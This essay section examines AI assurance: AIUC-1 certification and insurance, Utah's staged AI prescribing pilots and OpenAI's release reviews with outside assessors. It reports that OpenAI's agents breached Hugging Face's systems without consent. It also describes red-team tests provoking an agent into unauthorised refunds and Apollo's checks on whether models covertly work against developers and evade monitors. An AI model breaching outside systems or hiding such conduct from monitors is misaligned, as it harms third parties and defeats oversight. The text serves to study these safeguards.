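*Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an article in the start-up newsletter whyyoushouldjoin, describes a package of certification and insurance that AIUC sells to AI companies, with cover of up to $50 million. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them. AIUC's team helps clients fix gaps and then runs the tests. AIUC also reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate, and the client pays for all of this.

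In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser considers the chain of incentives behind AIUC-1 its most important weakness. AIUC writes the standard, tests against it, certifies the result and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, and the client picks one, so auditors have a reason to be easy to work with. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and ratings became inflated.

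AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. One founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments, which leaves insurance as a third way to encourage good behaviour. The argument has some force, because an insurer loses money if its tests don't predict failures, and over time it collects claims data that could show whether they do.

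Outside insurers back AIUC's policies, so the strength of AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on its share of the losses. Insurers also have a financial reason to attend only to harms that lead to claims. They pay nothing for a leak that nobody traces to the agent, or for damage above the policy's limit. They can also profit from insuring an agent that regularly causes harm if the premium is high enough. The finance director would learn from a cheap policy that an insurer expects few claims, but not that suppliers have agreed to the risk.

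In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC makes more modest claims than its clients do in their publicity. It discloses a commercial interest and states that certification doesn't guarantee safety. In its example, testers try to provoke an agent into attempting an unauthorised refund, and the report records the findings, the residual risk and any conditions. The bank, not the assessor, then decides whether to go ahead. AIUC also warns that if many institutions rely on a few assessors, they may all be wrongly confident for the same reason.

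A buyer also has to check which agent the certificate covers. According to Zeltser, the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data connections. ElevenLabs advertises that customers who build on its platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements met. An Italian property website certified its own voice agent in four weeks. Reusing evidence about shared safeguards makes sense, but the website's instructions and data connections are new, and an attacker would probably try those first.

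### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah law normally allows only licensed people to prescribe medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company and one product, for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for acne under such an agreement. Its app scans the patient's face, scores the acne, takes account of medical history and chooses from eight creams and gels.

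HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes supervision that loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10 per cent each month.

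The number of patients alone doesn't trigger a move. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets two further conditions for leaving the first stage, which are that physicians agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and that it misses no "hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that makes the app refuse a patient or refer them to a person, for example because they are pregnant, under 18 or have severe acne. A missed benchmark halts the advance. After a serious adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians. (The office's page describes two physicians approving each early prescription, where HealthDay mentions one.)

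These conditions are clear, but a test on 100 patients gives limited evidence that the app meets them. If physicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from about 89 to 98 per cent. The evidence on hard stops could be much weaker, because it comes only from patients who should trigger one. If there were ten such patients among the 100 and the app caught them all, it might still miss up to 26 per cent of such patients in the long run. Later checks would often miss a rare error. If there were five bad prescriptions in a month, a review of a 10 per cent sample would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all five, unless a patient complained.

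The scheme is defensible for acne creams mainly because the harm is small. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients choose to take part and can ask for a physician at any time, and the app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a dermatologist visit. Under its rule, the state becomes less willing to test a product as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

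Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows what the first stage can reveal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases over five months, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious.

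A 91 per cent agreement rate is hard to judge without a comparison, because two physicians reviewing the same patients would also disagree sometimes. The state now expects companies to publish the AI's rate of disagreement with physicians alongside a measured rate for pairs of physicians, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Even then, agreement only measures what physicians think of the prescription, so it doesn't show what happens to the patient.

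The sharpest dispute was over who had the authority to start a pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient before a prescription is renewed. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that the board's role is advisory and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to review the data.

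The objections had some effect. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the board before its pilot began. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state also changed the rule for ending advance review of Doctronic's renewals. The rule had required 250 prescriptions in total and now requires 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of a few common drugs could have allowed the AI to renew every drug on the list without advance review.

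Utah's AI office says that taking part in a pilot is not an endorsement, and that an agreement means only that a use is worth studying under supervision. A patient who collects a valid prescription may not notice the difference. The state does keep someone responsible, because each prescription has a licensed physician's name on it and the company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. But Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

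### OpenAI's release reviews

A model can harm outsiders before anyone approves its release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI has since added checks from the research stage onwards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to a wider stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sealed-off computers and monitoring. As more people gain access, safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour, so OpenAI asks for stronger evidence of it. The company has also introduced safety cases. It says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more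 time to meet its standards, which suggests that the process can delay a product.

OpenAI decides whether to approve its own models. Its reviewers may consult an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can oversee the decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. These people understand the models better than most outsiders could, but they are also responsible for the company's success.

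Outside assessors now look at part of the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says their work complements its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have access to unreleased models, training data and staff, as each assessment requires.

Apollo will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims are structured as an assurance case. The claim about detection supports the others; for example, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

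The assessors will publish their findings, with restrictions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The commentary welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Readers will at least see where evidence is missing, which they can't do with a safety case that stays inside the company.

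### Audit, refusal and conditional approval

Supporters of independent audits think approval needs better access and better auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information can't create enough trust, because many important details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception. They consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, while the top two are not yet feasible.

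Brundage and colleagues also address the conflict of interest in schemes such as AIUC-1. They propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and for research into ways of paying auditors that depend less on the company under audit. The group includes staff of AIUC and of three of OpenAI's four assessors, organisations that would gain from more auditing, although the proposals would make business harder for careless auditors.

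Critics believe that tests and certificates will make unsafe systems look respectable. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine alone should meet the same very high standards as people, and doubted that they could. Stanovsky and colleagues' case against relying on benchmarks also supports the critics' view. A certificate might even increase the danger if buyers accept it in place of tests they would otherwise have run on an agent.

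The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without approval. Companies can already deploy most commercial agents without a certificate, so refusing to certify any of them would leave the same agents in use and give buyers less information about them. In Utah, by contrast, the law kept AI systems from prescribing until the state suspended that law. Approval there exposes patients to a risk they would not otherwise face, so the state needs better evidence than a private certifier does when its client would have gone ahead anyway.

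A third group would approve systems only for narrow uses and on conditions. Kapusta and colleagues take this view for defence, AIUC for high-risk uses in finance, and Utah for medicine. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. Conditions limit the damage while evidence accumulates, and they give officials a middle option between full approval and refusal.

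Staged approval has weaknesses. The earliest users face the most uncertainty, and a few hundred uneventful cases reveal almost nothing about a disaster that happens once in 100,000 cases. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the original received. Someone must also be willing to enforce the conditions of approval once customers depend on the system. Staging therefore suits harms that are small, visible and reversible, and is a poor way to find out whether a system might cause a catastrophe.

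The payment agent fits that description fairly well. The finance director could let it pay bills of up to €500 to existing suppliers for three months, while a clerk checks every payment before it goes out. Suppliers would agree to this in advance and receive any misdirected money within two days. After 3,000 payments with no serious error, the clerk could check only a sample. If the agent made even one payment to an unverified account, clerks would go back to handling every bill.
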